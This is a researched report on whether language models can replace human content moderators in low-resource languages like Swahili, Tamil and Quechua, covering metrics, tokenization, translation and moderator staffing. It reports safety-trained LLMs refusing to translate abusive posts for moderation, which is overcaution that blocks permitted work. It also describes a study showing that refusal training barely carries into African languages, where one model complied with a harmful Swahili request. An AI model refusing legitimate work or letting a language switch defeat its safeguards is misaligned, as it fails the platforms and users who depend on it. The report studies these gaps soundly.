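# Can Language Models Stand In for Human Moderators in Low-Resource Languages?

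## What moderators do, which languages are low-resource, and the argument for replacement

Content moderation is the work of checking posts on an online platform against the platform's rules and acting on those that break them. Large platforms split the work between software and people. Much of the software consists of classifiers, fairly small models that learn from labelled posts and score each new post for one kind of harm, such as hate speech. The people are commercial moderators, who work for the platform or one of its contractors. In recent years platforms have also begun to use large language models (LLMs), which learn from a very large amount of text and can follow written instructions, so a platform can give an LLM the moderation policy and ask for a decision on a post.

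Moderation works worst outside a handful of languages, where it both misses harmful posts and removes legitimate ones. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 specialists in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. The paper describes companies that repeatedly failed to act on ethnic hate speech in Swahili and that took down Tamil news articles as dangerous speech.

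### One post, from detection to appeal

Suppose that two weeks before a Kenyan election, someone writes *Tuondoe madoadoa kabla ya uchaguzi*, Swahili for "Let us remove the spots before the election", in a Facebook group for a town's residents. The post could be about litter, or it could be a call to drive out neighbours from another ethnic group. One of the Swahili specialists told Shahid and colleagues that people used *madoadoa*, "spots", to spread hatred and violence around the 2007–08 election.

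The platform first has to find the post. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, states that its technology removes the vast majority of violating posts before anyone reports them. In this case the classifier gives a low score because every word in the sentence is ordinary, and the post stays up until a neighbour reports it. If the score had been very high, the post might have been removed without anyone reviewing it. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) described a system that may remove a post when it is nearly certain of a violation and sends less certain cases to people. Meta's *How review teams work*, updated in November 2024, describes much the same process.

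The report then joins a queue, which Meta ranks by how severe the harm could be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. Severity and likelihood both depend on what the sentence means. If the software takes it for a remark about litter, both come out low, and only a burst of shares will move the post up. Software also sends posts to reviewers with the right subject and language expertise, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*, but this works only if such a reviewer exists.

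Suppose a post containing *madoadoa* reaches a moderator. The moderator opens it in a review tool that, at Meta, highlights slurs for the region and shows definitions of certain words. If nobody has added *madoadoa* to the Kenyan list, the tool won't highlight it. The moderator reads the comments, where someone has named the street where most of the minority families live. The moderator must quickly decide whether the post is a threat, a clean-up notice, or a quotation from someone condemning the phrase. If it is a threat, the moderator must also decide whether it falls under the rule on hate speech or the one on incitement to violence. The remaining decisions are whether to remove the post, whether the account should lose privileges, and whether somebody needs to hear about the street name that day.

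The moderator removes the post and the author appeals, saying the group was organising a litter collection at the polling station. A second reviewer has to weigh that claim against the comments, the group's other posts and whatever they know about the town. If the first moderator had left the post up, the neighbour who reported it would have had an equally good reason to ask for a second review.

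### The tasks a stand-in would take over

Most research on LLM moderators tests one part of this job, labelling, which means deciding whether a post is harmful and in what way. A stand-in for the Kenyan moderator would need to do much more than that. *Content Moderation by LLM* (Huang, 2024), a legal scholar's critique of this research, reviews the literature and finds that most of it measures accuracy.

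A model that replaced moderators would have to interpret rules. A policy may forbid comparing people to filth without specifying whether "spots" counts as filth. Platforms sometimes narrow this task. In a case under its policy on dangerous organisations, Meta told the Oversight Board, which reviews some of its moderation decisions, that it prefers reviewers not to infer intent and that it removes a post when the user's intention is unclear. A person or a model can easily apply this default consistently, and it means that ambiguity counts against the person who posted.

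Escalation is a separate skill. Very few posts need it, but a correct decision that comes a week late is a failure. The moderator has to recognize, for example, that adding a street name to an ugly slogan makes it close to an instruction, and then pass the post to people who can act outside the platform.

Human moderators often do not explain their decisions. In the same case, two reviewers wrongly removed a post that the policy's allowance for reporting should have protected. Meta could not tell the Oversight Board why, because moderators need not record their reasons beyond classifying the violation. Huang thinks LLMs have more to offer here than in labelling. They could write reasons for each decision, gather context for human reviewers, sort hard cases from easy ones and give users a way to take part. Huang also lists hallucination, output that does not match the facts or the input, as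 an inherent risk of LLMs, so a fluent explanation can still be wrong.

An appeal is useful only if the second decision can differ from the first. A person who reviews the appeal brings their own interpretation of the post. If the same model makes both decisions from the same text and instructions, it will tend to repeat its mistake unless the appeal adds new information and the model gives that information enough weight.

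Moderators can also catch harms that no policy lists yet. The Swahili specialist told Shahid and colleagues that by the 2022 election, people were using a popular song, *sipangwi* ("I am not told what to do"), to spread hatred. Someone who lives in the country can notice that change, while a model has only its training text and whatever its operators add later. Meta also uses each reviewer's decision to train its technology. A platform that stops employing Swahili reviewers therefore loses a source of new labels in a language that has too few.

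### Which languages are low-resource

A low-resource language has little digital text and few labelled examples for a model to learn from, however many people speak it. Swahili is low-resource despite having about 100 million speakers. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with Dutch and Somali, which have about 29 million and 18 million native speakers. At the time of the paper's count, Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles and Somali had 5,500. Two standard catalogues of language datasets held 69 items for Dutch and 2 for Somali.

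Joshi and colleagues sorted nearly 2,500 languages into six classes by how much unlabelled and labelled data each has. They used Wikipedia pages to measure unlabelled data, meaning plain text, and counted datasets in the two catalogues to measure labelled data.

| Class | Available data | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none of either kind | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
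| 1 | Some text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | A small set of labelled data | Swahili, Zulu, Lao | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Plenty of text online, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | A great deal of text, less labelled data than class 5 | Vietnamese, Dutch, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | A great deal of both | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

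Researchers commonly count classes 0 to 2 as low-resource, class 3 as mid-resource, and classes 4 and 5 as high-resource. *SIB-200* (2023), a test of topic classification in about 200 languages, and *MLAIRE* (2026), a test of multilingual search, both use this grouping.

Studies of moderation use the term "low-resource" more loosely. Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026), in *SEAHateCheck*, a set of hate-speech test cases for Southeast Asia, call Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese low-resource. Nicholas and Bhatia (2023), in *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages*, count Vietnamese and Bengali as lower-resource, though they place Tigrinya, Navajo and Uyghur lower still. Yet Vietnamese is in the same class as Dutch. *Aya Dataset* (2024), a collection of training data for LLMs, lists Indonesian as mid-resourced and acknowledges that any grouping along a single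 dimension is imperfect.

Hämäläinen (2021), in *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!*, objected that researchers apply "low-resource" to almost any language that is not English. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers that use the term and found no agreed meaning. Some papers used it for a lack of data, others for a lack of money, linguists, basic software, or any say for the speakers in what gets built. They also found that languages in the same class can have little else in common. Zulu and Konkani are both in class 2, but Zulu has about six times as many speakers, and Konkani is losing speakers to neighbouring languages.

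The label "low-resource" can hide large differences between languages, as Quechua shows. This family of Andean languages has about 8 million speakers, and *SIB-200* places its Ayacucho variety in class 1. *A Survey on Recent Approaches for Natural Language Processing in Low-Resource Scenarios* (2020) found no accessible treebank, a basic collection of grammatically annotated sentences, for Cusco Quechua. Quechua specialists told Shahid and colleagues that technology companies rely on outdated Bible translations and colonial-era texts. *SIB-200* also tested GPT-4 on sorting sentences into seven topics, and the model scored 75.7 out of 100 in Vietnamese, 75.1 in Indonesian and 18.5 in Ayacucho Quechua. GPT-4 is several generations old and the scores will have changed, but a gap this large is reason enough not to treat a good result in Vietnamese as evidence about Quechua.

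Some of the class assignments are out of date. *SIB-200* puts Sinhala in class 0 and Indonesian in class 3, but a later classification, which *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026) follows, puts them in classes 2 and 4. A language's class can also obscure differences between its dialects. Standard Arabic is in class 5, but Moroccan and Tunisian Arabic have no class in *SIB-200*, even though Maghrebi Arabic has about 88 million speakers.

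### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a platform tests a system on 100 Swahili posts, 20 of which native speakers have judged harmful. The system flags 24 posts.

| | Flagged | Left up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Harmless | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

If the platform acts on every flag, the 12 harmless posts in the first column are wrongful removals, or false positives. The 8 harmful posts in the second column are misses, or false negatives.

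Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful, here 12 out of 24, or 50%. Recall is the share of harmful posts that the system flags, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. A system can raise one while lowering the other by flagging almost nothing or almost everything, so researchers often report F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which here is 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / (0.50 + 0.60), or about 0.55.

Plain accuracy, the share of all posts that the system labels correctly, is 80%, but a system that flags nothing would also score 80%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful posts labelled correctly (60%) and the share of harmless posts labelled correctly (68 out of 80, or 85%), which gives 72.5%. On this measure, the system that flags nothing scores 50%.

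All of these figures depend on where the platform sets the threshold for a flag, but AUC does not. AUC is the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen harmful post a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, and guessing gives 0.5. The 100 posts contain 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs, so a system that ranks 1,280 of them correctly has an AUC of 0.80. When posts get only a yes-or-no label, AUC equals balanced accuracy. This lets Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, compare a system's AUC with the balanced accuracy of a native-speaker annotator, a trained native speaker who labels posts for research. As they note, the comparison slightly favours the machine, because it gets credit for its whole ranking while the annotator gets one decision per post.

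Precision and F1 also depend on the base rate, the share of posts that are harmful before any filtering, which tends to be higher in test sets than in real feeds. If the same system, with 60% recall and 15% of harmless posts flagged, runs on 10,000 posts of which 100 are harmful, it catches 60 of the harmful posts and flags 1,485 harmless ones. Precision drops from 50% to about 4%, but balanced accuracy stays at 72.5%, so a reader who sees only balanced accuracy would not know that nearly every removal is a mistake.

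A single figure for a whole platform hides more. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) includes data on global enforcement precision. The languages with the most removals dominate any global average, and precision doesn't count the violating posts a system misses. Sabadin and colleagues therefore ask for the language gap, the difference in error rates between the best-served and worst-served languages, as a headline result. They also ask for wrongful removals and misses to be reported together. If a system flags almost nothing in Quechua because it can barely process the language, it will make almost no wrongful removals there, and that measure alone would make Quechua speakers look like the best-treated users on the platform.

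Each of these numbers depends on comparison with a correct answer, which is itself some person's judgement. Huang notes that Facebook has used a separate panel of three reviewers to check its first-line moderators, and doubts that hard cases have one right answer. Of the 43 free-speech cases that the US Supreme Court decided in the twenty years to June 2024, 26 drew dissents. Test builders often discard posts that labellers disagree about. Ng and colleagues had three native speakers label each test case and kept only those on which all three agreed. This gives the test clearer answers, but moderators also have to judge disputed posts, and the filter might well have excluded *Tuondoe madoadoa*.

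### The argument for replacement

Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that Meta would cut back on outside moderators. Meta presents AI enforcement partly as a way to cover more languages. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* says the new systems reach the languages of 98% of people online, up from around 80 languages. Coverage alone does not justify replacing moderators, since a system can accept posts in a language and judge them badly. The case for replacing them in low-resource languages needs four premises.

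1. The model labels posts at least as accurately as the people it would replace.
2. It understands local meaning as well as they do.
3. It holds up against people who write to avoid detection.
4. Speakers of these languages end up better served than they are now.

Huang summarises the optimists' case for LLMs. An LLM is trained on a far wider range of writing than a classifier trained on one labelled dataset, and it weighs each word against every other word in the text, so it should handle irony, idiom and context better. When a moderation rule changes, a classifier needs newly labelled posts and retraining, while an LLM may need only an edited instruction. This advantage should be largest in languages with the fewest labelled posts.

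Accuracy and local meaning are separate premises because an average can hide failures on the posts that matter most. In the table of 100 posts, the 12 harmful posts that the system caught might all contain well-known slurs, and the 8 it missed might all depend on local meaning, as *madoadoa* does. Getting better at detecting slurs would raise recall without better protecting the town's minority families. Evasion needs its own premise because people adapt to moderation, and a fixed test set doesn't capture that. Once a platform starts to remove *madoadoa*, people who want to keep saying it have a reason to misspell it, mix in English, or switch to a song.

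The last premise does not follow from the others. A model could match human moderators' decisions on every post while the platform closes the only channel Kenyan users have for reaching someone who speaks Swahili. The last premise could also be true when the first three are false, if the service was already bad enough.

Every premise changes depending on whether the system is compared with a trained native-speaker annotator, a commercial moderator, or no moderator at all because the platform has no one who reads the language. The system in the table catches 12 of the 20 harmful posts and flags 12 harmless ones. An annotator who caught 17 and flagged 4 would be better on both counts. A commercial moderator who reads Swahili as a third language might catch 9 and flag 15, which is worse than the system on both counts. If nobody was reviewing Swahili, all 20 harmful posts would have stayed up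 and no harmless post would have come down. The system would then remove 12 harmful posts and 12 harmless ones, and whether that leaves Swahili speakers better off depends on what the posts said and on whether anyone who can read them will review the appeals.

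## How language models judge posts in languages they have seen little of

A platform that wants software to judge the *madoadoa* post can train a classifier, give a general-purpose LLM the written policy, or use a guard model, which is a language model fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. These options differ in what they output and in how much work it takes to change a rule. All three are weaker in Swahili than in English because most of the text and labelled examples used to train them come from English and a few other high-resource languages.

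### Three ways to reach a decision

A platform that uses a classifier acts on posts that score above a threshold it chooses. Suppose a hate-speech classifier gives *Tuondoe madoadoa kabla ya uchaguzi* a score of 0.35. If the threshold is 0.8, the post stays up. Lowering it to 0.3 would catch the post, along with every harmless post that scores above 0.3. Moving the threshold takes seconds, but it only changes how strict the platform is. Changing the definition of hate speech, for example to include comparisons with dirt, requires new labels and retraining. Companies used to repeat this work for every language and every type of harm. By 2023, according to Nicholas and Bhatia, many had switched to fine-tuning more general language models, some of them multilingual.

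An LLM can take a moderation policy and a post as input and return a label with reasons. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download, to work this way. The platform can change a rule by editing a sentence in the policy. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) object in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that people still have to write, test and evaluate the wording, and that an instruction doesn't guarantee how the model will behave. Testing a rule in Swahili also requires Swahili speakers and labelled Swahili posts, so a platform that has neither can change the rule quickly but can't tell whether the change worked.

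OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes several limits of this method. In one internal test that gave the model several policies at once, the larger version labelled 46.3% of inputs correctly under all of them. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, and the LLM is slow and expensive to run on everything. For its own platform, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to decide which content its internal reasoning model will assess. In a low-resource language this could defeat the purpose of using an LLM, because if the small classifier gives the *madoadoa* post a low score, the LLM will not assess it.

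A guard model has its rules largely built in. Qwen Team, a group at the Chinese company Alibaba, fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million examples. The model labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe and names a category such as violence. A platform can treat "controversial" as either safe or unsafe, which gives it two levels of strictness without retraining. Larger changes need new examples, because the training data determines which text the model labels unsafe. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how doubling the share of safe examples made the model more permissive in borderline cases. Developers build most guard models to screen conversations with chatbots, so the training examples tend to be requests like "How to make a bomb" and the replies to them, rather than posts like a remark about neighbours in a town's Facebook group.

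### How skill passes from one language to another

A language model converts text into lists of numbers and adjusts them according to context. During training, words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar numbers, and in a model trained on many languages, these can be words from different languages. When engineers fine-tune the model on English posts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, it learns a boundary between the two groups. If a Swahili threat produces numbers close to those of an English threat, it falls on the harmful side of the boundary, even though nobody labelled any Swahili posts. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer, and it is the main reason to expect an LLM to work in a language with few labelled posts.

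Nicholas and Bhatia explain that a model that has never seen the Turkish words *yağmur* (rain) and *şemsiye* (umbrella) together can still connect them if it has linked each to its English equivalent. Relying on English can also mislead a model. The Basque word for dove, *uso*, is often a homophobic insult, which a model may miss if it relies on the English association of doves with peace. *Madoadoa* poses a similar problem because its dictionary meaning links it to the English word "spots". This kind of transfer should therefore work better for a plain death threat, which means much the same in any language, than for an insult that depends on local history.

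Shahid and colleagues interviewed researchers who warned that adding languages to a model of limited size can make it worse at all of them, an effect known as the curse of multilinguality.

### Fragments, long words and mixed languages

Before a language model processes a post, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single bytes. Most tokenizers build their vocabulary from the sequences that occur most often in their training text, so they usually keep common English words whole and split words from languages with little training text into fragments.

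In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) measured this for 20 African languages using translations of the same sentences. The figures below are for GPT-5's tokenizer. The last column shows how many words fit into 128,000 tokens, a common limit on how much text a model can take in at once.

| Language | Tokens per word | Cost per word relative to English | Words in 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
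| English | 1.22 | 1.00 | 105,108 |
| Hausa | 1.64 | 1.35 | 77,821 |
| Swahili | 1.87 | 1.54 | 68,386 |
| Yoruba | 2.26 | 1.85 | 56,680 |
| Zulu | 2.75 | 2.26 | 46,565 |
| Amharic | 8.97 | 7.36 | 14,272 |

Providers charge per token, so an Amharic word costs about seven times as much as an English one. The total cost of moderating a post rises much less when most of the prompt is an English policy. A 2,000-word policy in English takes about 2,440 tokens whatever language the post is in. A 20-word post adds about 24 tokens in English and 179 in Amharic, so the whole input is only about 6% longer for the Amharic post. The difference grows if the prompt also includes a long Amharic comment thread. It is smaller with some tokenizers, such as the one for Google's Gemma 4, where Amharic costs about 2.5 times as much per word as English.

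Counting tokens per word exaggerates the difference for languages that pack a lot into each word. The Quechua word *rimanqakuma* means "they will definitely speak". A Quechua linguist told Shahid and colleagues that it consists of *rima-* (speak), *-nqa* (future) and *-kuma* (emphasis). A tokenizer with little Quechua in its vocabulary might cut it into four tokens, *rim*, *anq*, *aku* and *ma*, but the English translation also needs four or five. The split still does harm because none of the fragments matches a unit of meaning, so the model can't easily reuse what it learns about *-nqa* from one verb in the next. The linguist reported that a tokenizer designed around Quechua grammar significantly improved results on later tasks.

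Tamil, Swahili and Quechua build words by adding parts to a root, so a single root can have thousands of forms, each rare even in a large collection of text. Older moderation systems try to solve this by stemming, which reduces words to their roots but introduces other errors. A Tamil researcher described how software often reduces *mulaicchu*, "nipples", a word that appears in sexual harassment, to *mulai-*, "sprout", after which the model ignores it. LLMs usually process text without stemming, so this mistake affects older classifiers more than LLMs, but rare forms remain a problem for both.

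People also mix languages within a post and often write in Latin letters, which makes it harder to identify the language. Tamil researchers told Shahid and colleagues that language-detection tools often can't separate Tanglish, a mix of Tamil and English, from mixes of English with Kannada or Telugu. Tools for collecting posts often labelled romanised and mixed text as English. If a platform uses the detected language to choose a classifier or reviewer, it can send a Tanglish threat to one that handles only English. A multilingual LLM doesn't need this step, but some of the researchers found that LLMs frequently misjudge mixed posts too, especially when names and spellings suggest that the writer is not Western.

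### Translated safety data and the number of languages

Developers who lack labelled examples in a language often translate English ones. To train PolyGuard, a guard model for 17 languages, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) used software to translate an English set of labelled prompts and chatbot replies into the other 16 languages. Each translation kept the label of the English original. This produced 1.47 million of the 1.91 million training examples. The rest came from real conversations between people and chatbots, which GPT-4o labelled.

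Kumar and colleagues then had people check 50 examples in each language. The raters gave the translations an average score of 81 out of 100. The majority labels for the English texts and their translations agreed at 0.94, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Individual raters agreed with one another much less, at 0.46. The check is good evidence that an English request for bomb instructions keeps its meaning in Thai. It isn't evidence that the data contains insults that exist only in Thai, because every translated example began in English.

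PolyGuard's 17 languages include Arabic, Hindi and Thai, but not Tamil, Quechua or any language native to sub-Saharan Africa, such as Swahili. Meta's Llama Guard supports eight languages, according to *PL-Guard* (2025), a test of guard models in Polish. Qwen3Guard's stated coverage is 119 languages and dialects, and the test sets for *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a newer guard model, span 133.

The number of languages a model supports is a poor guide to how well it judges posts in each of them. Thirteen languages account for about 94% of Qwen3Guard's training examples. All the others share the remaining 5.6%, or about 67,000 examples, and Qwen Team mentions translating its data into only 15 additional languages. For most of its 119 languages, the model must depend heavily on transfer from the languages it did train on. One of the main multilingual tests in Qwen Team's report covers 40 languages,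 but the results for 30 of them appear only as a single average, which could hide a very low score in any one.

Developers can also understate which languages their models handle. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guard models for Taiwan, found that some models whose documentation doesn't list Mandarin could still detect harmful Mandarin prompts, probably because they were built on multilingual models. It also notes that Qwen3Guard's large set of Mandarin examples doesn't distinguish between regions. A model may therefore do well in a language overall but badly in the variety used in one place.

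### Judging the original or translating it first

Another approach is to translate each post into English and give the translation to an English classifier. One well-trained classifier can then serve every language. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities, used AUC to compare this approach with judging the original posts in 17 languages, from Spanish to Amharic.

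The best translation system outperformed the best available classifier for the original language in 13 of 16 languages when the classifier was trained on a different kind of text from the test, such as video comments instead of tweets. It did so in only 3 of 7 languages when the classifier was trained on the same kind of text. A platform with good local training data therefore often does better without translation, but most low-resource languages have no such data.

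In a comparison between one fixed classifier for translated posts and one for the originals, translation helped least in the languages where platforms need it most, those with less text online and worse translation systems. The study measured the amount of text online using a web collection that contains about 605 million documents in Russian and 280,000 in Amharic.

LLMs with safety training sometimes refuse to translate abusive text, which leaves the English classifier with no post to score. Fine-tuning the LLM on translation examples reduced the refusals but sometimes made detection worse in low-resource languages. The study also compared the classifier with an LLM that judged the translation. In low-resource languages, the classifier did better in 6 of 7 cases. That result is from September 2025, and newer LLMs may perform differently.

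Even a correct translation can remove the word that shows a post is hateful. "Let us remove the spots before the election" is accurate English, but it loses *madoadoa*, the word Kenyans would recognise. Many slurs have no English equivalent, so the translator must choose between a literal version that sounds harmless and a guess at the intent. Slang is also a problem. Kenyan researchers told Shahid and colleagues that Google Translate favours an outdated form of Sheng, which mixes Swahili and English, over newer variants. Researchers in Tanzania found that it favoured Kenyan Sheng over standard Tanzanian Swahili. A model that judges the original post at least receives the word *madoadoa*, though it may not have learned what the word implies.

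### A test of whether English safety training carries over

If transfer works as developers hope, a harmful request in Hausa should produce much the same pattern inside a model as one in English. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues tested this for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (August 2026). They studied chatbots' refusals of harmful requests, which is a different task from labelling posts but depends on the same kind of transfer.

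The team began with a set of English requests that a chatbot should refuse. Native speakers of each language corrected a Google Translate version, then wrote a second version that kept the harmful intent but used local phrasing and references. The team ran the prompts through four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and recorded the models' internal numbers at the last token of each prompt.

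For English, they averaged the numbers for harmful prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result, E, is a direction that earlier research links to refusal. They calculated the same difference, T, for each African language and measured how much of the English signal it retained:

retained signal = (E · T) / (E · E) × 100%

The dot stands for the dot product, which is large when two lists of numbers point the same way. A result of 100% would mean that harmful prompts in the other language move the model as far in the refusal direction as English ones do. A negative result means that they move it the opposite way. For Swahili in Llama, E · T was 4.73 and E · E was 17.32, so the model retained 27.3% of the signal. These are the results for the direct translations in three of the models, taken from a middle layer:

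| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama exceeds 10%. The versions with local phrasing gave similar results, so unfamiliar cultural references can't be the main explanation. The models' behaviour was consistent with the measurements. On average, a model had about a 1% chance of beginning any of the standard refusals. In one case, Mistral wrote a fluent Swahili answer that complied with a harmful request, so it could evidently process the language well enough to answer.

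Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, because they didn't alter the internal signal to see whether refusals changed. Words split into many tokens may have distorted the measurements, particularly for Amharic. The probability of refusal is also hard to interpret, because a model that repeats itself or switches to another language scores low whether or not its safety training carried over. No model of this size has had explicit safety training in an African language, so the study couldn't include one for comparison.

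The largest uncertainty for moderation is whether a chatbot that answers a harmful request would still label it as harmful if asked. A model might also separate harmful from harmless Hausa along a different direction from the one it uses for English, which this method would record as lost signal. Developers could use that direction, but they would need labelled Hausa examples to find it. The study is therefore better evidence against relying on English labels alone than against using LLMs in Hausa at all.

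### Why the data is scarce

The 22 AI researchers and practitioners whom Shahid and colleagues interviewed for *Think Outside the Data* saw the lack of data largely as a result of decisions by companies and governments, whereas most technical work treats it as a fact about the language. Most of the interviewees worked at universities, and the others worked at startups, at firms that sell moderation tools, and at Meta, OpenAI and TikTok. Fifteen were native speakers of one of the study's four languages.

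The researchers first complained that they couldn't get enough data. Speakers of Swahili and Tamil write enormous numbers of posts, but the platforms control access to them. Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to study public posts, and X and Reddit restricted automated access to their posts. TikTok offered research access only in the United States and Europe. An interviewee at TikTok said that companies had become more guarded after ChatGPT came out because they wanted the data for their own language models. Some researchers gave up studying online harm in their regions. Others copied posts by hand or asked people to donate WhatsApp messages, but the resulting datasets were often too small to train a model.

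Money and equipment were also scarce. Swahili researchers couldn't buy the necessary chips in Kenya or Tanzania and relied on contacts in the United States. A Quechua linguist said that when their group approached Google about building better translation, the company proposed that they volunteer. An interviewee who had worked at Meta said that its safety team put the United States first because most revenue came from Western markets.

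Shahid and colleagues connect these accounts to colonial history. Colonial governments suppressed many of these languages, which left less written material to digitise, and the industry then designed its methods around English, which has plenty. On this view, more data alone would not fix tools that cut Quechua verbs in the wrong places or treat Tanglish as defective text. Nicholas and Bhatia's explanation is more economic. Once a good dataset is on the web, every company can use it, so no company has much reason to pay for it. Academics also have little incentive to work on these languages. Of 5,290 papers that the main association for language-technology research published between May 2022 and January 2023, 311 named English in the abstract and 27 named German, the next most common. Another 4,720 named no language, which almost always means they studied English.

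The interviews can't establish how common each problem is, and the interviewees stood to benefit from more funding and access. Still, their point about the platforms is hard to dismiss. Meta has far more Swahili text than any university does, so "data scarcity" is more a problem for outside researchers than for Meta. Meta may lack labels, but it could pay Swahili speakers to provide them.

### Whether scale can make up for missing labels

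Optimists argue that larger models with broader training need fewer labels. Results for Qwen Team's three sizes of guard model support this. On a test of harmful prompts, the smallest had an F1 of 90.2 in English and averaged 72.2 across the 30 less prominent languages. The largest scored 92.1 and 83.9, so the gap shrank from 18 points to about 8. OpenAI found a similar but weaker pattern on a test of general knowledge, which doesn't measure moderation. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 52.6% in Yoruba and 81.9% in Spanish, and the larger scored 60.2% and 85.3%, so the gap shrank from about 29 points to 25.

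Unlabelled text can help too. Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection*, gave small models extra training on ordinary web pages before fine-tuning them to detect hate speech. This raised their multilingual model's average F1 from 71.6 to 73.1 with seven labelled datasets, but only from 81.5 to 82.1 with sixteen, which suggests that web text helps more when labels are few. They also had LLMs produce labels. For Vietnamese, a small model trained only on these labels did slightly worse than one trained on human labels, with an F1 of 58 to 59 against 59.3, but the best combination of both reached 66.1.

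The study covered English, German, Spanish and Vietnamese, none of which is low-resource in the sense that Swahili or Quechua is. Dang and colleagues cite earlier work on 19 African languages, in which extra training on unlabelled text raised F1 by 1% to 30%. So the method can work where labels are scarce, but the range is too wide to predict how much a particular language would gain.

Scaling up a model also can't teach it about posts written after its training ended, such as those that turned *sipangwi* into a way to express hatred. To keep up, a model would need recent Kenyan posts and somebody to explain them. The platforms have the posts, but many of the researchers who could explain them have lost access to them.

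## The human moderators these languages have now

An LLM that judges Swahili posts badly could still improve their moderation, depending on who reviews them now. Some low-resource languages have no human moderators, and in many others the moderators come from the wrong country or work from machine translations.

### One model, three comparisons

Research papers usually compare a model with native-speaker annotators, who can take their time over each post and often label it in groups of two or three. Commercial moderators have to meet a daily quota, sometimes in a dialect or language they only partly understand. If a platform employs nobody who reads the language, harmful posts stay up unless a classifier catches them.

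The same model can look bad, adequate or good depending on whom it is compared with. This comparison uses the earlier example of 100 Swahili posts, 20 of them harmful, with the same invented results for the model and the annotator. The commercial moderator here reads Swahili well but has to work too fast.

| Reviewer | Harmful posts caught (of 20) | Harmless posts flagged (of 80) | Balanced accuracy |
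|---|---|---|---|
| Native-speaker annotator | 17 | 4 | 90% |
| Commercial moderator | 14 | 20 | 72.5% |
| Model | 12 | 12 | 72.5% |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The model performs clearly worse than the annotator. It does as well as the moderator overall, but the moderator catches two more harmful posts and flags eight more harmless ones. The model would score about nine points higher than the earlier moderator who read Swahili as a third language.

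The model also does better than having no moderator, but that result depends on the high share of harmful posts in the test. In the earlier feed of 10,000 posts, 100 of them harmful, the same model would remove 60 harmful posts and 1,485 harmless ones. This is better than leaving everything up only if one harmful post does at least as much damage as about 25 wrongful removals (1,485 / 60). Most people would probably accept 25 wrongful removals to take down a call to drive out the neighbours before an election, but not to take down a crude insult.

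Annotators are not always ideal either. For *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media*, Elswah (2024) held a roundtable with ten language researchers from Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania. Some had relied on students or friends to label Swahili data, and others had used AI tools such as ChatGPT. A paper that compares a model with "human" labels needs to explain who produced them, because they may have come from another model.

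### Who reviews Arabic, Swahili, Tamil and Quechua

Elswah's report is one of four case studies by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit in Washington. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares all four. Over 18 months, the project surveyed 562 frequent social media users, interviewed 69 people, including moderators and company policy staff, and held roundtables with 39 language-technology experts.

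| Language | Users surveyed | People interviewed | Who reviews posts on large platforms | Users reporting removals or restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maghrebi Arabic | 111 | 14 | Arabic speakers, whatever their dialect | 41% |
| Swahili | 143 | 23 | Mostly Kenyans | 22% |
| Tamil | 147 | 17 | Often English readers using machine translation | 58% |
| Quechua | 161 | 15 | A few Quechua speakers, who also review Spanish | 42% |

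Local partner organisations distributed the surveys online, so the respondents are not a random sample. About 85% of respondents to the Quechua survey had a university degree. Companies and their contractors discourage moderators from talking to outsiders, which makes the interviews valuable, but the people who agreed to speak may be unusual. Elswah also worked on the interviews that Shahid and colleagues conducted on the same four languages, so the two projects aren't fully independent. CDT finished its interviews in April 2025, before Meta's cuts to outside moderators.

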